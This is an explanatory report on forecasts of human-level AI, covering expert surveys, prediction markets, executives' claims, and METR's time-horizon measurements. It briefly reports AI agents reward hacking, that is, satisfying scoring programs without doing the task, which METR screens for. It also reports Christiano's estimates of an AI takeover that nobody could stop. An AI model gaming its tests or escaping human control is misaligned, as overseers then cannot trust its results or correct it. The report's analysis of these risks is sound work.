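The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now surveys a standing panel every month. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and a separate group drawn from the general public. The institute asked them about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses the strict definition of AGI, under which a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also be commercially available, reach that level (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This definition is easier to meet than "every task" in that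 it leaves out physical work, and its cost limit is more lenient than that of AI Impacts, which requires machines to be cheaper than people.

Panelists first gave the probability that AGI would exist before 2100, and the median expert said 80%. Then, assuming it would, they estimated when. The median expert's answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so they don't show that experts expect AGI by 2050. The overall chance for each year is the conditional chance multiplied by 0.8, the estimated chance that AGI arrives this century.

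| By the year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

These figures put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 below 50%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens in about 2057 if the chance rises in a straight line between the known points. The same calculation for the superforecasters, who also said 80% but gave a median of 2047, yields a 40% chance by that year. These results are approximate because the institute took the median of each answer separately, and multiplying two medians does not give exactly the median panelist's overall estimate.

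The panel also decides by majority whether AGI has arrived, so its members are forecasting their own vote. That vote could come years late if they are slow to recognise AGI, or too early if they are easily impressed. The detailed definition leaves less room for argument than most, but the panelists still have to judge whether a machine outperforms the 90th-percentile negotiator.

Forecasts about other people's opinions are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average expert said 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. But an expert who expects 23% of the panel to choose that scenario may be quite sure that most will choose another. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on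 its *Introducing LEAP*.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's founding paper, attributes roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Much of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if the experts talked until they all agreed. The paper also found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads.

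### Markets and the rules for settling a bet

Prediction markets give earlier dates than either the surveys or the panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* found in early 2026 that the markets' central estimates were in the 2030s. People can revise these forecasts daily, but each one depends on written rules about what counts as success.

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts and build a public record of accuracy, has two well-known questions on the subject. One is about when the first "general AI" will arrive. To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who can exchange text, images and audio with it try to tell it from a person. It must average at least 90% on a large set of academic questions and solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt. It must also assemble a detailed model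 of a Ferrari racing car, given a suitable robot body and the instructions. A system that could do every office job but not assemble the car would therefore not qualify.

The other question concerns "weakly general" AI, which must pass an easier Turing test and a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, score well on a school mathematics exam and play the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* skilfully. A system might do all of that and still be unable to hold down a job. Neither date is a forecast of AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, although commentators often use them that way. Forecasters also have to guess whether anyone will run the tests.

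### Knowing AI and knowing when

Researchers who build AI systems understand what current methods can do. To say when human-level AI will arrive, they would also have to predict investment, chip production, other people's discoveries and perhaps regulation, and their training doesn't make them especially good at that. In the 2022 tournament, expertise gave specialists no clear advantage over superforecasters.

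In 2022 the superforecasters were more doubtful about AI than the experts, but in the 2026 panel they expect AGI slightly sooner, in 2047, while the experts expect it in 2050. They also expect that by 2028 AI will complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, while the experts expect this by 2030. The two studies surveyed different experts, so the comparison is rough. Still, the forecasts of people with a record of accuracy are no longer a reason to think that AI specialists are exaggerating.

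Grace sees little reason to think her surveys' forecasts are highly reliable, and would treat them as rough estimates that need closer study. She defends the surveys on the grounds that governments have to guess about AI anyway, since a decision to regulate it or leave it alone rests on some expectation about the future. The pooled guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of the official in charge.

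The answers also go out of date quickly. When AI Impacts published its fourth survey, the replies were 21 months old and predated AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In April 2026 the review of AGI forecasting still cited 2047 as the latest survey result, more than a year after researchers had told AI Impacts 2042. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

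In the AI Impacts surveys the date has moved closer every time, but that pattern alone is not enough to assume that researchers would now say something like 2035. Forecasters who expect to bring their date forward next year already have a reason to do so today, so a group that keeps moving in the same direction has probably been too slow to learn from events. The surveys alone can't show whether it is still too slow. Researchers may have caught up by the end of 2024, or they may have overreacted to two years of impressive chatbots. None of the surveys or panel forecasts takes account of METR's report on Anthropic, which appeared four weeks after the Cybernews poll closed.

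## What company leaders and prominent scientists say, and what their word is worth

The people newspapers quote most often on human-level AI chose to speak, so they are not a random sample. Most of them run AI companies, work on AI safety or are known for criticising the industry, and nearly all have something to gain from being believed. The value of each statement as evidence depends on whether the speaker would have made it even if it were false.

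Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, a claim is stronger evidence the more likely the speaker is to make it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose a listener gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving within two years, and a chief executive then announces that it will. If he was 90% likely to say so if it were true and 80% likely if it were false, the listener should raise the estimate only to about 22%. If a scientist had made the announcement instead, and she was 60% likely to do so if it were true and 15% likely if it were false, the listener should raise the estimate from 20% to 50%. These numbers are invented, but real speakers also differ in how closely their claims track the truth.

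### Forecasts with and without dates

Kahn reported the January statements in this table in his article on the Davos meeting, which Altman did not attend. The November posts appeared on X, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*.

| Speaker | Date | Statement | When events could prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | AI will replace the work of all software developers within a year, and half of white-collar jobs will disappear within five | January 2027 and January 2031 |
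| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | 50% chance of AGI "within the decade" | Never, since he allows an equal chance that it won't arrive |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Before the January meeting | We are already slipping past AGI towards superintelligence | No date or test given |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | January 2026 | Language models will never reach human-level intelligence | Whenever one does |
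| Alexandr Wang, Meta | 22 November 2026 | Superintelligence "is arriving" | No date or test given |
| Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX | 22 November 2026 | "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" | Depends on what he means |

Amodei is the only one who gave firm deadlines. That makes his forecasts only slightly better evidence than a vague claim, because a company benefits from an optimistic forecast immediately and faces the consequences of a mistake later, if at all.

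Hassabis's "within the decade" could mean by 2030 or by 2036, and his estimate of five to 10 years fits 2036 better. He said that today's systems, which include the Gemini models whose development he leads at Google, are "nowhere near" AGI. An executive selling a product has little reason to say that unless he believes it, although the remark also plays down the claims of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Altman's statements are much harder to test. In June 2025 he said that OpenAI had "recently built systems that are smarter than people in many ways", but he didn't specify a test that would show it. Musk wrote "super intelligence" as two words, the spelling that the US government now uses for all AI. His post is trivially true in the government's sense, but he probably meant much more, since he added "Welcome to the Singularity".

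Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, often appears as the sceptic in news reports about AI risk. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, he sees no credible scenario in which humanity dies out in the near term, though he thinks AI could worsen cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. Someone could share this view about extinction and still expect human-level AI next year.

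### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 16 September Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, privately briefed members of Congress. He said that they had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to set limits on AI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). That is a deadline for legislation, not a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. For its arrival he described other people's forecasts, which he said had shrunk from 30 or 50 years to 10 or 20, and then to "only a few years" among many researchers. The large surveys of researchers give later dates.

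Paul Christiano, who helped invent a training method that made ChatGPT possible and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave three lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. The transcript is in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", meaning that AI systems would control events on Earth and nobody could stop them. He described any figure as subjective opinion, because he has no model that yields a probability and no comparable past events to draw on. He put the chance at roughly even if companies build AI in the fastest and easiest way they can. He hopes the actual chance is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to do that.

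Christiano's forecasts have moved towards faster progress. Patel, who interviewed him some years earlier in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, described his timelines as "relatively modest", at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In his second lecture, Christiano said that if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). He also raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress will keep accelerating from 50% two months earlier to about two-thirds, but warned that the data deserved little confidence.

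It is less clear whether he raised his estimate of the danger. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Many people would call a 15% chance of that a high risk, so when he said "high risk" in November, he may have been describing the same estimate in stronger words.

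Other people dropped Christiano's qualifications as they repeated him. In introducing the lectures, the podcast host Rob Wiblin first said that the risk might be as high as 50% without further precautions, but later spoke of driving it "down from 50%". Antena 3 reported a warning that many people would most likely die in an AI accident in the near future. Christiano had actually said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Someone with a 20% chance of dying in an AI accident, an 18% chance of dying of heart disease, and smaller chances of dying of anything else fits his description but will probably not die because of AI.

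Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has moved his forecast in both directions. Mother Jones quotes him as writing in November that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all". Earlier in the year, according to a headline, he had pushed his forecast for AGI back to 2034. Someone who only wanted to frighten people would have had no reason to announce that delay, so announcing it makes his return to 2027 somewhat more credible.

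Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, based his statement on a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. A mathematician at Anthropic had just announced the proof, which he produced with the company's Claude models. Wang argued that AI research is "much less intellectually demanding" than such a proof, so AI should soon be able to automate it, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). Common Dreams pointed out that nobody had yet verified the proof. Even if the proof is correct, Wang's argument assumes that a system able to do the harder intellectual task can also do the easier one, and researchers who made that assumption about chess were wrong. Wang also said that models still lacked "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation", and some of those gaps could take years to close.

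### The case that it is marketing

Many critics regard such statements as advertising. A company that claims to be close to superintelligence can raise money and recruit staff more easily, and make its current products look more powerful. Meta's behaviour in 2025 fits this account well. According to Quartz's *Meta restructures AI teams to focus on superintelligence*, the company was reportedly offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an internal memo that superintelligence was "coming into sight". In July he published a letter declaring it "now in sight". *Mark Zuckerberg Says Superintelligence is ‘Now in Sight’* (Jackson, 2025) noted that the letter also promoted smart glasses, which Meta sells, as people's future "primary computing devices".

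Warnings can also work as advertising, since a product that might overpower governments sounds impressive. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, reports that civil liberties groups accuse technology executives of spreading fear to set countries against one another, so that governments will invest to win a race.

Wang's warning met similar suspicion. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, observed that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down or asked governments to do so. In a follow-up post, Wang praised Zuckerberg's call for all AI companies to devote most of their computing power to serving customers rather than to recursive self-improvement. That policy would suit Meta, whose AI already had more than a billion monthly users in 2025. But Wang's main evidence was a rival's achievement, which would be an odd choice if he were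 trying to promote Meta.

Because these claims are useful marketing, executives would probably make them whether or not they were true, so their word deserves little weight. But executives also see unreleased models and internal data that outsiders cannot, so some may have good reasons for their claims but be unable to prove them without helping competitors.

### Speakers who sell no AI

People outside the companies make similar claims. Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues, who argue that AGI already exists, work at a university. Fithian agreed with the main point of Wang's essay and called for an immediate stop to the training of new frontier models, which would hurt every company in the business. Hinton resigned as a vice-president of Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실"* (2026). He gave up an influential job to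 issue his warnings, so it is hard to doubt that he means them.

These speakers may have other interests, however. Hinton co-founded the AI Safety Foundation, which organised Christiano's lectures, and Christiano runs a nonprofit research centre. Infobae, citing Gizmodo, says that alarm helps safety groups raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that motive. Christiano doesn't talk like a fundraiser when, in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he puts his own centre's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

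Many of the people giving warnings also know one another. Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, who issued a similar warning in November. People who read the same reports and discuss them with each other are likely to make the same mistakes, so a second warning from the same circle adds less evidence than the first.

Companies sometimes act on their warnings even when doing so hurts their business. Wang says Meta delayed its Muse model for months over safety concerns. If so, Meta gave competitors time to get ahead, which it is unlikely to have done just for publicity. But a model that is good enough at hacking to be dangerous may still be unable to do most jobs. The delay is therefore better evidence that Meta takes the risks seriously than that human-level AI is near.

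Sceptics have money and reputations at stake too. LeCun's new company is developing an alternative to language models, and investors have more reason to back it if they think language models are a dead end. He held the same opinion at Meta even though, he says, it made him unpopular, so he is probably sincere, but he could still be wrong. Marcus would lose some of his standing if language models reached human level. An academic post does not guarantee that an opinion is well supported. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, declared that there is "no risk superintelligence is coming" and gave no reason in the quoted passage.

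### The European Commission's "next year"

In May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated company executives' forecasts about AI in a speech at the Annual EU Budget Conference (von der Leyen, 2025). She was arguing for a more flexible EU budget, and said that officials allocate 90% of it in advance and so cannot respond quickly to events. She gave AI as an example. When governments negotiated the current budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She went on, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

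The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, requested the evidence under freedom of information rules. After what the group called a lengthy process, the Commission supplied statements by Amodei, Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. All three lead companies that profit from high expectations of AI. Huang's example of the viral app shows that they also don't mean the same thing by human-level AI.

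On 10 November 2025 the council published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the statement. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported 73 signatories from Europe and North America, and a week later there were more than 200. In the letter, whose opening appears in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), the signatories called the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" and asked the Commission to examine companies' claims carefully and seek impartial scientific evidence.

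A Commission spokesperson defended the speech to RTÉ (*Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*), saying the Commission was not predicting human-level AI in the next year, only saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested". The spokesperson added that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios. This is easier to defend than the speech's claim, which gave a year and mentioned no other scenario.

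The scientists were right about the sources. The comparison in the speech is also weak, because much of the apparent 24-year shift may come from asking different people. A date around 2050 is close to what AI researchers were predicting in surveys when governments negotiated the budget, whereas "next year" came from chief executives. The researchers' date had also moved closer by the time she spoke, but the latest AI Impacts result then available still put human-level AI more than 20 years away.

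Her forecast is hard to judge because "approach human reasoning" has no agreed test. By November 2026 the leading models had surpassed people at mathematics, so she could claim to have been right. Her critics could quote Hassabis, who said in January 2026 that AI was nowhere near human level. The letter faulted the executives for lacking "formal proof", which no forecast of a new technology can have.

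Shrishak and Birhane (2025), who helped write the letter, say in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the problem goes beyond one sentence, since the Commission's AI strategy also expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They link such language to public spending, including about €7 million over three years on the Commission's own AI system and nearly €200 million on cloud contracts with Amazon and Microsoft. The contract payments date from 2020 to 2024, so the speech cannot have caused them. The speech's case for a flexible budget also did not depend on the forecast, because the fact that experts disagree about AI by decades would have supported it too.

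In September 2026 von der Leyen told the European Parliament that the chief executives of the most advanced AI companies thought it "time to slow down" on self-improving models, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). She didn't name them. Executives have less to gain from asking for a slowdown than from promising human-level AI within a year, so this testimony is stronger than the statements behind her 2025 speech. Even so, a slowdown could help the leading companies if it kept newer rivals from catching up.

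## What tests of AI capability show, and how far trends can be extended

Outsiders can check a test score, whereas they have to take an executive's forecast largely on trust. The best-known tests come from METR, which estimates how long a programming task can be before an AI system fails at it half the time. That length was about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and about a working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. If this growth continues, it will pass a working month between early 2027 and early 2028, depending mainly on which years a forecaster uses to calculate the trend. However, a computer can mark the answers to most of these tasks, and the newest models do much worse on METR tasks that require judgement.

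### How quickly benchmarks fall

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It compares AI systems fairly if they all attempt the tasks under the same conditions, but a high score is direct evidence only about tasks of that kind. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of language models that by 2018 could beat people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

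Benchmarks also become less useful for measuring progress once the best systems answer nearly everything correctly, because scores can hardly rise any further. Researchers call such benchmarks saturated. Some recent benchmarks went from almost impossible to nearly solved in little more than a year.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI system into simple game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal. People can solve all of them. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI system scored 0.5% when the test came out in March. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

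On the same day Astra also scored 99.9%, but with a different harness, the software that passes information to a model and manages what it keeps in view. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the 62.7% came from the standard harness the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, while the 99.9% came from a harness with features that OpenAI had designed. Anyone comparing Astra with other models should therefore use 62.7%. The higher score is relevant to what Astra can do with its maker's own tools, but comparing it with the 30% from July would credit the model with an improvement that came partly from the software.

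FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when Epoch declared the tier saturated. Between those dates, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The revision can't explain the rise, because a score of 97.6% means 42 of the 43 problems were solved, which would be 84% even of the original 50.

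A rise in test scores from 5% to 98% doesn't show how much better the models became. If all the problems on a test are about equally hard, a modest improvement can take a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them. If their difficulty varies widely, the same improvement might add only a few points.

### One scale for many tests

Epoch AI tries to get around saturation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test. GPT-4 scores about 126 and Astra 167.

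The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two rates of growth for the leading models. Epoch estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

The index has no natural unit, but Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, reports a rule of thumb for converting it into task lengths. Among the models METR tested, a gain of about five points on the index went with a doubling in the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year means that task length doubles every 130 days, and a gain of 16.4 points means that it doubles every 111 days. METR's direct measurements give similar figures, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because the rule comes from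 METR's results.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any existing scale can settle whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". He argues that a scale could do so only if each step represented the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. No measure of AI capability meets this condition, so a steady rise of 14 points a year could reflect how Epoch built its scale as well as how AI improved. Epoch's index is more reliable for ranking models, since that requires only that a higher score means a better model.

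The index also depends on which skills people have chosen to test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, but these focus on programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding, because companies can check the answers automatically. Epoch found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, but had only about a year of earlier data to compare against. Epoch warns that skills that are harder to check may not have improved as quickly.

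### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring AI ability in a more familiar unit, the time people need for a task, and called the result a time horizon. METR has since extended their set of tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR first times people on its tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For some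 tasks METR has no reliable timings, so it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

An AI agent (a model with tools and software that let it work through many steps) then attempts each task six times. A program scores the results, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length, so that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from 10 to 20. The curve amounts to a short formula:

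odds of success = (h ÷ t)^k

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Odds are the number of successes per failure. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are one to one, which is a 50% chance.

For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two figures imply that *k* is about 0.58, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. On the same curve, Opus 4.5 has roughly a one-in-three chance of completing a 16-hour task.

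The time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can complete, though people often misread it as the length of time an AI can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it first estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

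### The series so far

The figures up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Lee says Opus 4.6 doubled the previous record, held by GPT-5.2, which implies about six hours for GPT-5.2. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
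| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (likely range 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Added to METR's chart in May 2026 | At least 16 hours (likely range 8.5 to 55) |

The last two ranges are so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, it needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, wrote of the Opus 4.6 result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Nobody could therefore tell whether the jump from six hours to 12 in two months was a real acceleration.

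Adding harder tasks has helped only briefly. METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new version as "nearly saturated". Longer tasks are also expensive to time. If three people each attempt the same month-long task, METR has to pay for three months of skilled work to get a single reliable measurement.

### How fast the horizon doubles

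The table contains at least two trends. The horizon doubled about every 160 days from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (45-fold growth in 29 months) and about every 90 days from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 (fourfold growth in six months). METR uses many more models and a proper statistical fit, but it also has to choose a starting point.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. A forecaster who uses only the models released since 2024 doesn't have to assume that progress in 2019 is a good guide to progress now, but has fewer models to work with, so one unusually good or bad result can change the estimated trend.

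Analysts who looked at the same series at different times also got different answers. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024, 135 days for 2025 to date and 210 days over the longer run. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, with Kokotajlo moving from 5.5 months to four and Lifland to 4.5.

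One of their reasons was that METR's new set of tasks had steepened the trend even for models METR had already tested. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with the old tasks and 89 with the new ones. The trend became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimates for two early models, both versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised those for the later GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. METR points out that the new doubling time is within the margin of error of the old one.

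### From 16 hours to a working month

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate when the horizon will grow from Mythos Preview's 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours. That is an increase of about 10.4 times, or 3.4 doublings. The wait is 3.4 times the doubling time, so it varies widely depending on which of METR's doubling times the forecaster uses.

| Models included | Doubling time | Wait from 16 to 167 hours | Date, counting from 8 May 2026 |
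|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 300 days | March 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | About 440 days | July 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | About 665 days | March 2028 |

The choice of period moves the date by a year, and the starting figure is also uncertain. If the true horizon of Mythos Preview was 8.5 hours, reaching a month takes 4.3 doublings, or about 380 days at 89 days per doubling. If it was 55 hours, reaching a month takes only 1.6 doublings, or about 140 days.

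For more distant targets, the choice of period matters more than the starting figure. A working year of about 2,000 hours is seven doublings from 16 hours, which takes about 620 days at the fastest rate and 1,365 at the slowest, a difference of two years. The uncertainty about the starting figure still adds up to eight months at the fastest rate, because it is a fixed number of doublings however distant the target is.

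The trend may also change. METR found that an exponential curve, in which the horizon doubles at regular intervals, fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. It has seen no sign of a slowdown. But growth that will eventually level off also looks exponential in its early stages, so the good fit can't rule out a later slowdown.

*METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect a slowdown. It puts the new trend at roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold under METR's original seven-month doubling time, and links the faster pace to companies' rapidly rising spending on reinforcement learning. Companies can multiply that spending while it is small, but not once it takes up a large share of their computing power. The post therefore predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, though it still says the current rate suggests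 that AGI may be only about three years away.

### Why a month-long task is not a month of a job

A 167-hour horizon would not mean that an AI could replace an employee for a month. METR counts a task as long only if people can't easily split it into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A bookkeeper's month might consist mostly of invoices, queries and reconciliations that take minutes or hours each. An AI could have a long enough horizon for each of these and still fail at the job because it doesn't know which supplier always pays late or what the manager agreed with a client last year.

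METR's human testers lack that background too. METR therefore compares a two-hour task with what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and says that someone familiar with the project might be much faster. Naam reports estimates that an expert in the field could be up to 10 times as fast. If so, a task listed at 167 hours might take such an expert about two working days.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, the critic Nathan Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require the careful use of a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a mistake. In real work, an engineer who deletes a customer's database can't just try again. METR found that AI agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially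 when people judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no help in predicting whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. He also objects that METR's human timings come from a small, unrepresentative group. Both are good reasons to distrust the absolute lengths of the time horizons, but weaker reasons to distrust the trend. If METR's timings were all three times too long, every horizon would shrink to a third and the doubling time would stay the same.

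The trend could still mislead if tidy and messy work are improving at different rates. In follow-up research, METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some kind of work is a hundredth of that for software, it is 6.6 doublings behind, which is about 19 months at 89 days per doubling and three and a half years at 196. These delays are short for such a large gap, but they assume that the other field keeps improving as fast as software does. Epoch found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

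### Reliability, cheating and faulty tasks

A 50% success rate is enough for some tasks, such as looking for a bug when a failed attempt does little harm, but it is far too low for payroll. METR's chart for 80% success, as Naam describes it, gives Mythos Preview a time horizon of four hours, compared with at least 16 hours for 50% success. If the same ratio held when the 50% horizon reached 167 hours, the 80% horizon would be only about 42 hours.

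Many jobs need a success rate above 80%, which METR can't measure reliably. The curve for Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of about seven seconds at 99% success, but that figure is unreliable because it lies far outside the range that the curve fits well and because a few defective tasks would be enough to distort it. If 2% of the tasks were impossible as written, even a perfect system would score only 98%. METR says that the trends for 50% and 80% success are very similar, and it expects similar trends at higher success rates.

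AI agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score. Counting these runs as successes would exaggerate the model's ability, but counting them all as failures might understate it, since some of the models could have done the task without reward hacking. The decision matters most for the longest tasks. With six attempts at each of five tasks, reclassifying six of the 30 runs changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

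Faulty tasks can also penalise a model for following instructions. Metavert describes a problem discovered in January 2026, when agents lost credit even though they had correctly aimed for a stated score, as instructed. METR removed some flawed tasks when it revised its task set that month. Like the errors in FrontierMath, such faults usually make AI look less capable than it is, whereas undetected cheating makes it look more capable.

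### METR's November report

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November 2026, reports how publicly available models performed on a new set of tasks relevant to AI research, including much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

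That is a doubling time of about 110 days, somewhat longer than the 89 days METR found in January but much shorter than the 196-day average since 2019. Going from a 40-hour week to a 167-hour month takes another 2.1 doublings. At the new rate, that would take about seven and a half months from Astra's release in September, which points to spring 2027. The new tasks make the 40-hour starting figure more reliable than the 16 hours for Mythos Preview, but the objections about tidy tasks and 50% success still apply.

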